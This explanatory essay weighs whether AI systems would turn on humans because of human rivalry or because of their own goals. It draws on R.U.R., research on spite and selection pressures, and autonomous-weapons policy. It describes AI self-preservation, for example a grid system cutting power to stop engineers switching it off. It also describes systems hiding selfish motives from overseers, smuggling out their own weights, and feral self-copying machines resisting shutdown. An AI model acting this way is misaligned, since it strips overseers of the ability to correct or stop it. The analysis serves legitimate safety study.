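# Would autonomous machines act against humans because of human rivalry or because of their own goals?

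## What it means for a machine to have a motive against humans

People wondered whether machines might turn on their makers long before anyone could build a machine capable of it. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now study this question, which depends on what would move a machine to act against people at all. One answer is human rivalry, meaning competition among the states, armies and companies that build the machines. Another is that the machines would have goals of their own, and that people would stand in the way. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which introduced the word "robot", dramatizes both answers.

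The play takes place on an island where a company mass-produces artificial workers. In the English version of 1923, the company's director, Domin, announces a new line called "National Robots". Factories in every country will make them in different colours and with different languages, and people will egg them on until "every Robot will hate every other Robot of a different factory mark". The plan is partly a case of human rivalry breeding hatred in machines, but Domin wants the robots to hate one another so that people will be safe from them. He announces it after a robot revolt has broken out, which he wrongly believes is over. Nobody carries out the plan. Moments after he announces it, a colleague brings in a handbill in which the robots order one another to kill all mankind and save the factories and railways. On the island they spare one man, a builder named Alquist, because he works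 with his hands as they do.

In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the robots that destroy humanity are the old universal ones, which belong to no nation and have no rival factory to hate. Human rivalry enters the story earlier, when governments make soldiers of robots. A newspaper reports that robot troops have killed over seven hundred thousand people in occupied territory, evidently at their commander's order. When the besieged humans look for someone to blame, the scientist Gall accuses Europe of teaching the robots to fight, and then himself, because he secretly made a few hundred of them more irritable. Busman, the company's accountant, blames sheer numbers, because the world kept ordering robots until they were stronger than people. In a fuller translation of the play, the robots give Alquist their own reasons. They wanted to live and to be like people, people had given them weapons, and they had learned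 from history books that being like people means killing and dominating.

A play proves nothing about machines. Popular Science's *Robots Are Evil*, an article on the myth of the killer machine, interprets the robots as stand-ins for the working class, and a web introduction to the play, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, quotes Čapek's complaint that he had been much more interested in men than in robots. Still, the characters' explanations describe different mechanisms, and comparing them requires defining a few terms.

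### Reading a motive from behaviour

An autonomous machine takes in information about its surroundings and chooses its own actions over time, without anyone directing each step. A robot vacuum cleaner that plans its way around the furniture is a simple example. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) quotes a broader description, in which AI systems also adapt to change and "create and pursue goals". Much of the disagreement about machines and humanity is over whether machines can be said to "create" goals.

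A motive is the goal or preference that explains why a system acts as it does. If a dog waits by the dinner table and lunges when the family leaves the room, its motive is to get the food. The word describes behaviour and does not imply feelings. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining things the intentional stance, in which we treat a system as if it had beliefs and desires and use them to predict what it will do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that taking this stance assumes nothing about the system's real nature.

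*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes interpretationists, philosophers who hold that having desires just is behaving in a way that others can suitably interpret as rational. According to *Can AI systems have free will?*, Dennett's criterion makes the usefulness of treating a machine as an agent at least good evidence that it is one, while sceptics reply that its algorithms leave no room for real agency. Whether machines would fight people does not depend on who is right. A machine that cuts off a city's electricity to stay switched on causes the same blackout whether or not it feels anything.

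Motives are hard to identify in practice because the same behaviour can fit several of them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of a dog near unattended food. Observers know roughly what drives a dog, so they can infer its beliefs from its actions. With language models, the systems behind chatbots, they know neither the beliefs nor the drives, if any, so many explanations fit the same behaviour. A pure chatbot also only talks, so observers cannot check its words against its other actions. A chatbot's threat is therefore weak evidence of a motive. A system that operates switches provides more evidence, particularly if observers can change its circumstances and watch what it does next.

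A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. If a woman buys a train ticket to see her sister, the visit is roughly her final goal and the ticket is an instrumental one. If her sister turns up at her door, she no longer needs the ticket. People can give a system a final goal directly. *AI Wellbeing* mentions a software character that Park and colleagues built in 2023, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. This is a harmless example of a designed motive, meaning one that people put into a machine on purpose.

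A misaligned machine pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. For example, a company that wants a telephone assistant to solve customers' problems might train it to keep calls short and end up with one that hangs up on anyone with a difficult problem. Misuse, by contrast, is harm done by a machine that is doing what some human wants.

Definitions of misuse vary, which affects how harms from human rivalry are classified. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) counts a harm as misuse when the user instructs the system to cause it against the developer's intent, and as misalignment when the system knowingly causes it against the developer's intent. A weapon that an army builds and then fires at its enemy fits neither definition, because the developer and user want the same thing, but it does count as misuse in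 the broader sense.

Making machines more obedient does not solve both problems, because a machine with no purposes except its owner's will still act against humans if its owner wants it to. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

### Five ways of acting against people

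A system that runs a country's power grid might harm the people of a city in at least five ways, and each has its own remedy.

| Way of acting | What the grid system does | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Under orders | Blacks out the city because a general told it to | A new order from the general |
| From spite | Blacks out the city because the residents want light | Nothing, as long as the residents still want light |
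| As a means to something else | Cuts the city off every evening because that is the cheapest way to balance supply and demand | A cheaper way to balance the grid |
| As a side effect | Saves money by running power lines so hot that they start fires, which it foresees and ignores | A goal that counts the fires as a cost |
| In self-defence | Cuts power to the city's control room because engineers there are about to switch it off | The engineers dropping their plan, if the system can rely on that |

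A resident could not tell during a blackout whether the cause was a general's order, spite or thrift. Each entry in the right-hand column can be tested by changing that one thing and seeing whether the blackouts stop. The column also shows why the motive matters for preventing the harm, since a peace treaty would address the general's order but not the overheated lines.

Spite is a final preference that another party's wishes be frustrated, and it is the closest thing in the table to what people call hate. It persists even when the harm brings no gain. A spiteful grid system would black out the city even if that set back its other goals, whereas a system that cut power only to save resources would leave the lights on as soon as doing so used fewer resources.

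A means is easy to confuse with a side effect. When the system cuts the city off to balance the grid, cutting off the residents' power is the means. The fires are a side effect, because the system would save exactly as much money if the houses along the line stood empty. Strictly speaking, it has a motive to save money and no regard for the people in those houses, but no motive against them. Side effects still belong on the list because the distinction doesn't make the residents any better off.

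A machine that causes harm unknowingly does not have a motive to cause it. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an AI agent running a power grid causes an outage by overloading a transmission line that it does not know needs maintenance. They call this a mistake, and they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to handle most such cases. No motive explains the outage, so it is not evidence about whether machines would turn on people.

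Self-defence is a special case of acting as a means, because staying in operation helps the system pursue its other goals. It deserves its own row because it arises only when people try to switch the system off, or when the system predicts that they will.

Motives can also be mixed. Gall believes that the robots in the play hate everything human, yet their handbill orders them to save machines and raw materials, and their leader, Radius, spares Alquist because he can build for them. Hatred alone would not explain sparing a useful man, so the robots may well also have wanted to take over the world in working order. As a real risk, Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that gets a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The harm would then come from both the machine's goal and the human's ill will.

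### An enemy, or everyone

When the grid system blacks out a city for the general, it acts against some humans on behalf of others. The robot soldiers in the play do the same. When Domin's wife Helena reads of the massacre, she protests, in the fuller translation of Čapek's play, that people gave the order. However many people die, such a machine is acting for the people who command it in a quarrel between humans.

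A machine that acts against humans in general is not fighting for any human side. Its targets include the people who built it and the people who give it orders. An obedient machine would do this only if someone ordered it to, and few generals want their own country destroyed. Stories about machine revolts tend to say little about why the machine turns on everyone. In *The Terminator* (1984), as Popular Science quotes it, the defence network Skynet came to see all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side". In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), American, Soviet and Chinese war computers merge and turn on the whole species. Rivalry explains why such weapons exist and why they are so dangerous, but not why they stop distinguishing between friend and enemy. Popular Science attributes Skynet's attack to fear rather than malice, which counts as self-defence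 in the table.

Everyone can also lose without any machine acting against humans in general. Suppose two countries at war each have a grid system, and each system blacks out the other country. Neither country has electricity, but this would be a human war, perhaps a terrible one, with machines as the weapons. An argument that rivalry leads to such a war does not show that it leads to a conflict between machines and humanity. Domin's National Robots depend on the same distinction, since he is betting that their hostility towards one group will not spread to others. He may be wrong, but no definition can settle whether he is.

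### Sufficient, necessary and contributing causes

A sufficient cause is enough to bring about a result. A necessary cause is one that the result requires. A contributing cause makes the result more likely but is neither sufficient nor necessary. The grid system must control the switches to black out the city, so control is necessary. It is not sufficient, because the system could control the switches and keep the lights on. If the system is obedient and controls the switches, the general's order is sufficient. The order is not necessary, because spite or thrift could lead to the same blackout. A heatwave that strains the grid is only a contributing cause.

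The people trapped in Čapek's factory are confused about whether Gall's changes to the robots caused the revolt. Gall confesses to the changes, but Busman says they cannot matter because Gall altered only a few hundred robots, about one in every million. The altered robots were too few to do the killing by themselves, but the revolt might not have started without them. In the fuller translation of Čapek's play, Gall's best robot, Damon, has gone to a firm in Le Havre, the port where robots form their first union, and Radius, whom Gall also made differently, leads the attack on the factory.

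Rivalry among humans is sufficient for a conflict between machines and humanity if it would cause one without any other factor once machines are capable enough and control enough. It is necessary if no such conflict could arise without it. A single machine that turned on people in a world without rivalry would show that rivalry is not necessary. No such world exists, so the closest test is whether a machine acts against people when its task involves no human opponent or competitor. Even if rivalry is neither sufficient nor necessary, it might still contribute a great deal, for instance by putting weapons under machine control or by leaving developers too little time to check what they have built.

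Shah and colleagues set aside a class of "structural risks", harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, and that a change in one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented. An arms race can work this way, because it would continue even if any one company dropped out. This makes it hard to name a culprit, and each participant can easily feel blameless.

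Writers hold four main views about where a machine's motive against humans would come from. The first is that it would come from human rivalry, either because people build machines to fight and hate or because competition lets the more ruthless machines spread faster than the rest. The second is that almost any final goal would produce it, because very different goals lead to the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. The third is that a machine has only the drives its makers give it, so it would have no motive against humans unless people supplied one. The fourth is that the cause lies in the situation, because two parties who cannot trust each other to keep a bargain may fight even when both would have preferred the bargain.

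## The view that people would build machines to fight and hate

The simplest way for human rivalry to give machines a motive to act against people is for someone to build it in deliberately. Rivals want machines that can defeat the other side's machines and soldiers, so they give them adversarial aims, such as destroying a column of tanks. They also make the machines increasingly independent, because a machine that waits for a human decision tends to lose to one that doesn't. On this view, people eventually lose control of the machines, which keep fighting after they are told to stop or attack people who were never the enemy.

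Armies already buy machines built to fight, but the claim that such machines would turn against humans in general is harder to defend. A machine that hunts tanks is designed to have a motive against their crews, but something else has to happen before it has a motive against everyone.

### Warwick and de Garis

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Reading University, made a version of this argument in *March of the Machines* (1997). He thought a machine takeover was almost inevitable once machines became more intelligent than people, and he expected arms races to keep pushing armies to give their robotic weapons more autonomy. His article *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997) describes a defence system that responds to an enemy attack by launching missiles or pilotless fighter planes without human action. If the system were intelligent, it might decide to fire first, particularly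 if the enemy had an intelligent system too. The side with the more intelligent system would win, and war would become "a chess game for machines, with humans as the pawns". Neither side could safely switch off its machines, because doing so would leave it exposed.

The point about switching off is the strongest part of Warwick's case because it explains how people could lose control of a weapon that never resists them. A general who believes the enemy will attack as soon as he switches off his own system will leave it running, even if he no longer trusts it. However, the system in this example fires early to win a war for the people who built it, not to act against them.

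Warwick relies on other motives to explain how this would lead to a conflict with humanity. One is self-preservation. Andrew (1999), reviewing the book's revised edition, *In the Mind of the Machine*, explains that Warwick sees the threat in machines that are given or evolve a goal of preserving themselves. Autonomous weapons are particularly likely to have this goal built in, but Warwick thinks the greatest threat may come from systems such as stock-trading computer networks, because they act too fast for humans to check them. The other is disregard for lesser creatures. Connor (1995), in *Machines 'could take over planet'*, reports Warwick saying in a speech that people could not rely on intelligent robots to be kind when people themselves are unkind to less intelligent animals.

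Neither of these motives requires a war. As with Skynet, rivalry explains why the weapons exist but not why they would turn on everyone. Andrew also thinks Warwick is "jumping the gun" in expecting a deliberate takeover soon. A breakaway group of machines would have to fight people who still had loyal machines, which is a much harder contest than one machine against one human brain.

Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher who tried to build artificial brains in the 1990s, also predicted a war, but one between people. In his 2005 book *The Artilect War*, humanity splits over whether to build "artilects", machines with godlike intelligence. The Cosmists want to build them, and the Terrans want to stop them because of the danger to humanity. De Garis expects the two sides to find no compromise and to fight a war late this century that kills billions.

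This war could happen without the machines having any motive, and people might fight it before they have built the machines. The danger from the artilects comes afterwards, when they colonise the universe and leave humans behind to die out sooner or later. That sounds more like indifference than hatred. De Garis's story shows how rivalry over machines could be catastrophic, but he is arguing that humans would fight each other.

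### What "hate" could mean in a machine

Neither Warwick's missiles nor de Garis's artilects show spite, because they don't want to frustrate people for its own sake. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) counts an agent as spiteful even if it wants this only under some conditions.

A simple formula expresses the idea:

*U* = own payoff − *s* × other's payoff

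Here *U* is what the machine tries to maximize, and *s* is how spiteful it is. A machine with *s* = 0 ignores the other party's payoff. A machine with *s* = 0.5 will give up one point of its own whenever doing so makes the other party lose more than two. A machine with negative *s* is kind, because it counts the other party's gains as partly its own. The formula is a simplification because it reduces people's preferences to single-number payoffs.

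Spite can also be limited to certain targets. Macé and colleagues distinguish generalised spite from vengefulness, which is aimed at those who seem to have done wrong, and from spite towards a particular group. In the formula, a vengeful machine has a positive *s* only for those it classes as wrongdoers. Domin's National Robots in *R.U.R.* would have had a positive *s* for robots from other factories and, he hoped, *s* = 0 for people.

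### How training could produce spite

A machine can end up with a positive *s* even if nobody writes one into it. Developers train modern AI systems by repeatedly adjusting them towards whatever scores well, and spite might score well. Macé and colleagues describe four ways this could happen and changes to training that might prevent it.

The most direct mechanism is a reward for relative performance. Suppose developers test two systems against each other and keep the one with the higher score. One system is losing by 10 points to 12, but it can take an action that lowers its own score by 1 and its rival's by 4, so it takes the action and wins by 9 to 8. If the developers had judged each system by its own score alone, the action would have lost it a point for no benefit. A system wins when its score minus its rival's is positive, and that difference is the formula with *s* = 1. A system that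 has its rival's failure as a goal in itself will therefore do well in this kind of training.

A system whose only goal is to win would behave the same way, so developers can't tell from the scores which of the two they have produced. To avoid the problem, Macé and colleagues suggest selecting systems on absolute performance and replacing zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, with tasks that teach the same skills. An army would find this advice hard to follow, since beating an opponent is the skill it wants.

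Spite can also benefit a machine by changing how others act, which makes it a commitment device. Suppose two machines compete for a bridge worth 10 points. If one backs down, it gets nothing and the other gets 10. If they fight, each loses 5. A machine with *s* = 0 that expects a fight will back down, because 0 is better than −5. For a machine with *s* = 0.5, backing down is worth −5, because the formula subtracts half of its rival's 10 points. Fighting is worth −2.5, because its rival's loss makes up for half of its own. The spiteful machine would rather fight, and an ordinary rival that knows this will back down. If both machines are spiteful, they fight and each loses 5 points. This is one way spite can make a peaceful deal harder to reach.

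Macé and colleagues point out that, in the game-theoretic models behind this idea, selection favours spiteful preferences only when rivals can observe them. They propose leaving out of training any games in which a player does better by giving way when the other is bold.

The third mechanism is imitation. Many systems learn from human examples, and people often retaliate even when they have nothing to gain. A system that copies them closely may develop a preference for retaliation. Even people who feel no spite can set a bad example, because negotiators often treat a deal as more zero-sum than it is. Developers could filter out these examples or instruct the people who provide them to avoid such behavior.

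Spite could also arise when a system applies a lesson from training to situations where it no longer makes sense. Human revenge may be an example. It probably evolved because it deters attackers, yet people in economic experiments take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. In machines, this could happen if a group of systems learns to punish any cheating forever. None of them then cheats, so the punishment is never used during training and its harshness is never corrected. Macé and colleagues suggest searching for situations that provoke conflict and penalising spiteful responses to them. Developers could also reward systems for benefiting others, which would offset pressure towards spite, whatever its source.

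These mechanisms are plausible, but they rest on game theory and comparisons with human evolution. Macé and colleagues offer no experiment in which a trained system became spiteful. They are not confident that developers could reduce spite in a misaligned system, because its final goals might not follow predictably from its training. They also see a risk in removing spite from a well-meaning system, since rivals who know it lacks spite might offer it a worse deal, but they expect this effect to be small. Developers would also need to distinguish spite from justified punishment, since they may want a system to punish others for breaking an agreement.

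Macé and colleagues note that an unconditional desire to do great harm to others is rare in humans, whereas hostility to outsiders is more widespread and seems to have played a large part in genocides. This is some evidence that, if machines acquired spite as people did, rivalry between groups would be more likely to make them hate a particular group than everyone.

### How far machines are now built to fight

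In 2004, Warwick told the BBC in *Robots ... Friends Or Foes?* that the American military was aiming for "autonomous fighting machines" by 2020, so that its soldiers would stop coming home in body bags. Armies have moved in that direction, but more slowly than he expected. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, a November 2026 Associated Press report published by WFTV, cites activists who say that in some conflict zones armies have used drones that can strike targets independently, but not yet widely. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, mentions concerns about weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Human oversight varies, so these reports don't show that machines chose all of the targets.

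Such weapons are hard to count because countries have not agreed on what they are (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A 2012 US directive, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the definition should also cover the software that combines sensor data and picks the targets. Under that definition, a drone with a human pilot could be part of an autonomous weapon.

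The 2023 version of the American directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, assigns responsibility for developing and using these weapons and sets guidelines to make failures rarer and less harmful. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented it, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it sets requirements for weapon systems but does not prohibit any particular one. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The memorandum also directs the military to adopt AI quickly while ensuring that the systems are "steerable, and controllable" and respect the chain of command.

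The memorandum also requires that no company or adversary be able to disable a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This fits Warwick's point about the off switch, because a country at war treats anyone else's ability to turn off its weapons as a weakness. But the government means to keep that ability for itself, unlike the people in Warwick's scenario.

The Pentagon is also reorganising around autonomous weapons. The National Law Review reports in *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed a memorandum on 30 September 2026 planning for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The Army plans to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and autonomous fires (artillery and similar weapons) by the 2028 fiscal year. By December, support in Congress for the new command looked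 doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders wrote in October that the Pentagon would decide which systems to expand and which to cut based on their performance in competitions, exercises and combat. This rewards performance against rivals, but it applies to the products the Pentagon buys. It would encourage spite only if manufacturers trained their software on similar contests, and even then the software might learn to win without learning to want anyone harmed.

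*March of the Machines* called for an anti-proliferation treaty, and almost thirty years later countries are still discussing whether to have one for autonomous weapons. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, ended a conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate binding rules. Anews reports in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* that they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations, but the convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. Khaama Press lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of the stricter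 approach.

The early steps of the argument therefore look sound. Rival powers want machines that can fight with less human involvement, and some of the countries that lead in building them don't want binding limits. But this isn't evidence that anyone is building machines to hate.

### From an enemy to humanity

A weapon can attack a target without hating it. Eshelman and Derrick (2015) make this point in *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?*, an article in an American military journal. They cite malicious software such as the "I Love You" worm of 2000 and the "Code Red" worm of 2001, which had no hostile intent or human emotion. The simple goals that people had assigned to these programs were enough to affect economies and defence departments around the world.

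Spite would make most weapons worse. A drone with a positive *s* for enemy soldiers might waste ammunition on men who had surrendered, or keep attacking during a ceasefire because the ceasefire benefited the enemy. Commanders want a machine that stops when they tell it to, and the White House memorandum requires that kind of control. An army therefore has a strong reason not to build a disobedient machine deliberately, though it could still do so by accident.

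Even a machine that hated the enemy would not necessarily hate humanity. *Moths to the Flame*, a book about computer technology, argues that wars will never be fought only between machines, because each side will try to hurt the other side's people. That is a good reason to fear autonomous weapons, but such a war would still be between groups of humans.

Defenders of the view can reply that armies sometimes benefit from a reputation for spite. Suppose an attack would destroy most of a country's cities and leave it with nothing to gain by striking back. An enemy may decide that attacking is safe if it expects the country's machines to weigh the consequences of retaliating, but may be deterred if it expects them to take revenge. This gives a government a reason to want machines that punish an attack no matter how much harm that does to its own side.

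Deterrence is a weaker reason to want machines that hate, because a government could get the same deterrent by ordering an obedient machine in advance to retaliate, provided the enemy believed the order would stand. Macé and colleagues make a similar distinction when they say that developers should prevent AI systems from punishing others out of a desire to harm them, as opposed to a desire to deter bad behaviour. And a machine built for revenge would still have a particular target, the attacker.

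A more worrying reply is that the machine's aims might spread beyond the intended enemy. Part of the difficulty is telling people apart. Dylan Evans, a lecturer in autonomous systems who debated Warwick on the BBC in 2004, pointed out that to avoid harming humans, a robot must be taught what a human is and how to tell one from a mannequin. Teaching a weapon to tell an enemy from a friend must be harder, since the two may differ only in their uniforms. But if a drone shoots its own side because it misread a uniform, it has made a mistake about its target and its aims have not changed.

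A weapon could also learn a broader aim than its designers intended. Suppose developers train it in thousands of simulated battles where everyone who interferes with it is an enemy. It might learn to attack enemy soldiers, or to attack anyone who interferes with it. Both aims would earn the same score in training, and the difference would show only when the weapon's own operators tried to switch it off. In experiments, language models trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour went on to behave badly in general, which makes this possibility hard to dismiss.

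If that happened, people would have deployed the weapon, and fought the battles it learned from, because of human rivalry. But nobody would have designed its motive for acting against its operators, and it would be misaligned in the same sense as a telephone assistant that learns to hang up on difficult customers.

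## The view that competition would select for hostile machines

Human rivalry might also produce hostile machines even if nobody designs them to be hostile. Suppose hundreds of companies each use whichever AI system earns them the most money, and the best earners tend to be slightly greedier for computing power than the rest. No company wants greedy machines, but after enough rounds of choosing the best earners, most of the machines in use are greedy. This is selection, in which variants that spread faster make up a growing share of a population.

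Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applies this idea to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour selfish machines even if many developers want kind ones, because other developers will build less scrupulous systems that outcompete the kind ones.

### The conditions for selection

Hendrycks takes three conditions for natural selection from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Members of a population must differ from one another (variation), later members must resemble earlier ones (inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differences in fitness). None of these conditions requires genes or living things, so they can apply to products. In one of Hendrycks's examples, the web browser Chrome won users with new features while Internet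 Explorer lost users, and Microsoft's replacement for Internet Explorer runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

AI systems seem to meet all three conditions. Companies and armies want systems for different jobs, so the systems vary. Developers base new systems on old ones, and even when they train one from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before. Customers adopt some systems more widely than others.

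Hendrycks also cites the Price equation, a formula for how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If successors inherit the trait exactly, it reduces to:

*change in average trait* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is how much of the trait a system has, *w* is the number of successors it leaves, and *w̄* is the average number of successors. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when systems with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. The trait then becomes more common, and it becomes less common when the covariance is negative. The equation doesn't specify which traits go along with leaving more successors.

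Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish machines. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and a competitor tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent has a few more profitable options, so it will tend to earn more. The stricter company must then relax its rule or lose business. Being hard to switch off could also help a system spread. If a company can remove one agent in an afternoon but would have to rebuild its accounts department to remove another, the second is more likely to survive the next round of cuts. Competition also weakens the checks that might catch such behaviour, because companies that go months without having to correct a system will stop paying people to watch it.

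Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread, often at others' expense. Such behaviour requires no ill will. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother will then mate again sooner, and genes for doing this spread whether or not the lions hate cubs. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with colleagues, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI that helps engineers build a smarter but less understandable successor has behaved selfishly, even if the engineers are pleased with it.

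Selfishness in this sense is much broader than having a motive against people. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential systems would have no motivation to cooperate with humans, which doesn't require a motive to harm them. His historical evidence is that developers moved from programs like Deep Blue, the 1997 chess champion whose rules people could inspect, to systems that learn by themselves and that even their makers do not fully understand. That is a good example of competition making developers give up control for performance, but it doesn't show that the newer systems are more selfish.

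### How fast a greedy variant would spread

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work behind modern AI, gives a shorter version of the argument in BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024). He says the industry already builds some self-preservation into chatbots so that they keep working when a data centre has problems. If one of two chatbots is slightly more self-interested, he argues, it will grab more data centres because they can make it smarter. The chatbots are then competing, and Hinton predicts that "the most competitive one wins, and we will be left in the dust".

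Two years later Hinton emphasised competition between companies instead. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports a New York talk in which Hinton traced human tribalism to millions of years of competition between warring bands of chimps. He expected that the race to make the smartest AI would lead to "things that aren't nice beings towards us". Here people compete and the machines are their products, whereas in the 2024 version the chatbots compete for themselves and could continue even if the companies stopped.

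A simple example shows how quickly a small advantage could matter. Suppose that 1% of the AI systems in use hold on to more computing power than their tasks require, and that this lets them spread 10% faster than ordinary systems in each round, where a round might be one generation of products. There is 1 greedy system for every 99 ordinary ones at the start, and the ratio grows by a factor of 1.1 each round:

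*greedy systems per ordinary system after n rounds* = (1/99) × 1.1ⁿ

The greedy systems make up half the population when 1.1ⁿ equals 99, which takes about 48 rounds. They take about 25 rounds to reach 10%, so they would be easy to overlook for half of that time. By round 71 they make up about 90%.

Now suppose inspectors find and retire 15% of the greedy copies each round. The greedy variant's relative growth is then 1.1 × 0.85 = 0.935, so its share shrinks every round until it dies out. The inspectors only need to remove more than about 9% of the greedy copies per round for this to happen, because 1.1 × 0.91 is almost exactly 1.

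Hendrycks's worry, in this example, is that rivalry will push the inspection rate below 9%. Inspection costs money, and a company that retires its most profitable systems may lose customers to one that doesn't. The calculation doesn't depend on why the variant spreads, though. If 1% of systems were unusually polite and spread 10% faster because customers liked them, they would also reach half the population in about 48 rounds.

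### Domesticated machines

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, yet people have bred many kinds to be meek and obedient. When one of these dogs attacks a human, people often kill it or keep it from breeding. Aggressive dogs therefore tend to leave fewer puppies, and selection makes aggression rarer.

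Boudry and Friederich think the important question is who controls reproduction. An animal is domesticated if humans decide which individuals breed, and by this test AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. Selection tends to produce selfish creatures when it is blind, meaning that nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. Hendrycks treats the difference between natural and artificial selection as theoretically unimportant. Boudry and Friederich agree that both satisfy Lewontin's definition, but argue that the difference is crucial for predicting which traits will spread.

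They distinguish "domesticated" from "safe". People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army that kept only its most lethal AI systems would be domesticating them in the same sense. But the army would be choosing aggression deliberately, so the motive would be designed rather than an unintended result of competition.

Competition might still force companies to breed selfish machines against their wishes. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer over the decades despite commercial competition. Passengers avoid dangerous airlines, accidents bring expensive lawsuits, and governments enforce standards. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and its workings are difficult to understand. But they see no reason why this should favour selfishness in particular, since breeders improved crops for centuries without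 knowing about DNA.

Customers and regulators can select against a trait only if they can detect it and have a reason to avoid it. The comparison with aviation therefore works best where failures are obvious and harm the buyer. Plane crashes are obvious and harm the airline's customers, but a company whose AI agent quietly keeps computing power that belongs to someone else may never find out, or may profit from it.

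Selfish systems might also hide their selfishness from the people selecting them. Boudry and Friederich respond that this argument is close to circular, since a system needs a selfish motive before it has a reason to hide one. This is a fair reply to the claim that selection would create selfishness from nothing. It is less reassuring if selfishness first arises another way, such as through a mistake in training, because hiding it would then help those systems survive.

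Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money, blind selection could take over, and the systems might strive for dominance and resist being switched off. This could happen through an accidental release or a deliberate contest. In a scenario they quote from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, the military tries to breed the ultimate soldier by having millions of robots fight for control of a factory inside a walled jungle and letting the winners reproduce.

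They add that highly intelligent machines would probably plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) gives a reason not to find this very reassuring. It compares ordinary Darwinian evolution with two alternatives, one in which successors inherit what their predecessors learned and one in which a system also generates and selects its own variants. When learning is effective enough, the first alternative adapts faster than Darwinian evolution and the second adapts faster still, but faster adaptation can also lead sooner to whatever behaviour a mistaken objective favours. A machine that plans its successors still needs a standard for judging them, and planning ahead does not correct that standard if it is wrong.

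### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher revived the evolutionary warning in the journal PNAS. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve by Darwinian selection. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the standard of success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. This distinction is close to the one Boudry and Friederich draw between domesticated and feral systems.

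A developer who writes fifty versions of a chatbot instruction, tests them and varies the best one is acting as a breeder. Müller and colleagues' example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a reply to their paper, Boudry notes that Tierra produced parasites, deception and arms races much like those in nature. But people kept these programs confined to the simulation.

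Müller and colleagues expect danger before AI reaches human-level intelligence, because a replicator does not have to be clever to be harmful. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, mentions the rabies virus, which evolved to manipulate and exploit mammals far more intelligent than itself. Humans and AI systems also use some of the same resources, so a program that spreads well enough will sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive. This would be a side effect, like the fires in the grid example.

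They also think that breeding could fail to keep machines under control. Breeding cows for milk does not make them harder to control, but AI developers select systems for intelligence, which may make them better at deceiving people and escaping. Boudry replies that decades of selecting chess programs for skill have not made them any harder to control. But a chess program's skill applies only to chess, whereas a system selected for writing software and persuading customers learns skills that would help it escape if it ever had a reason to.

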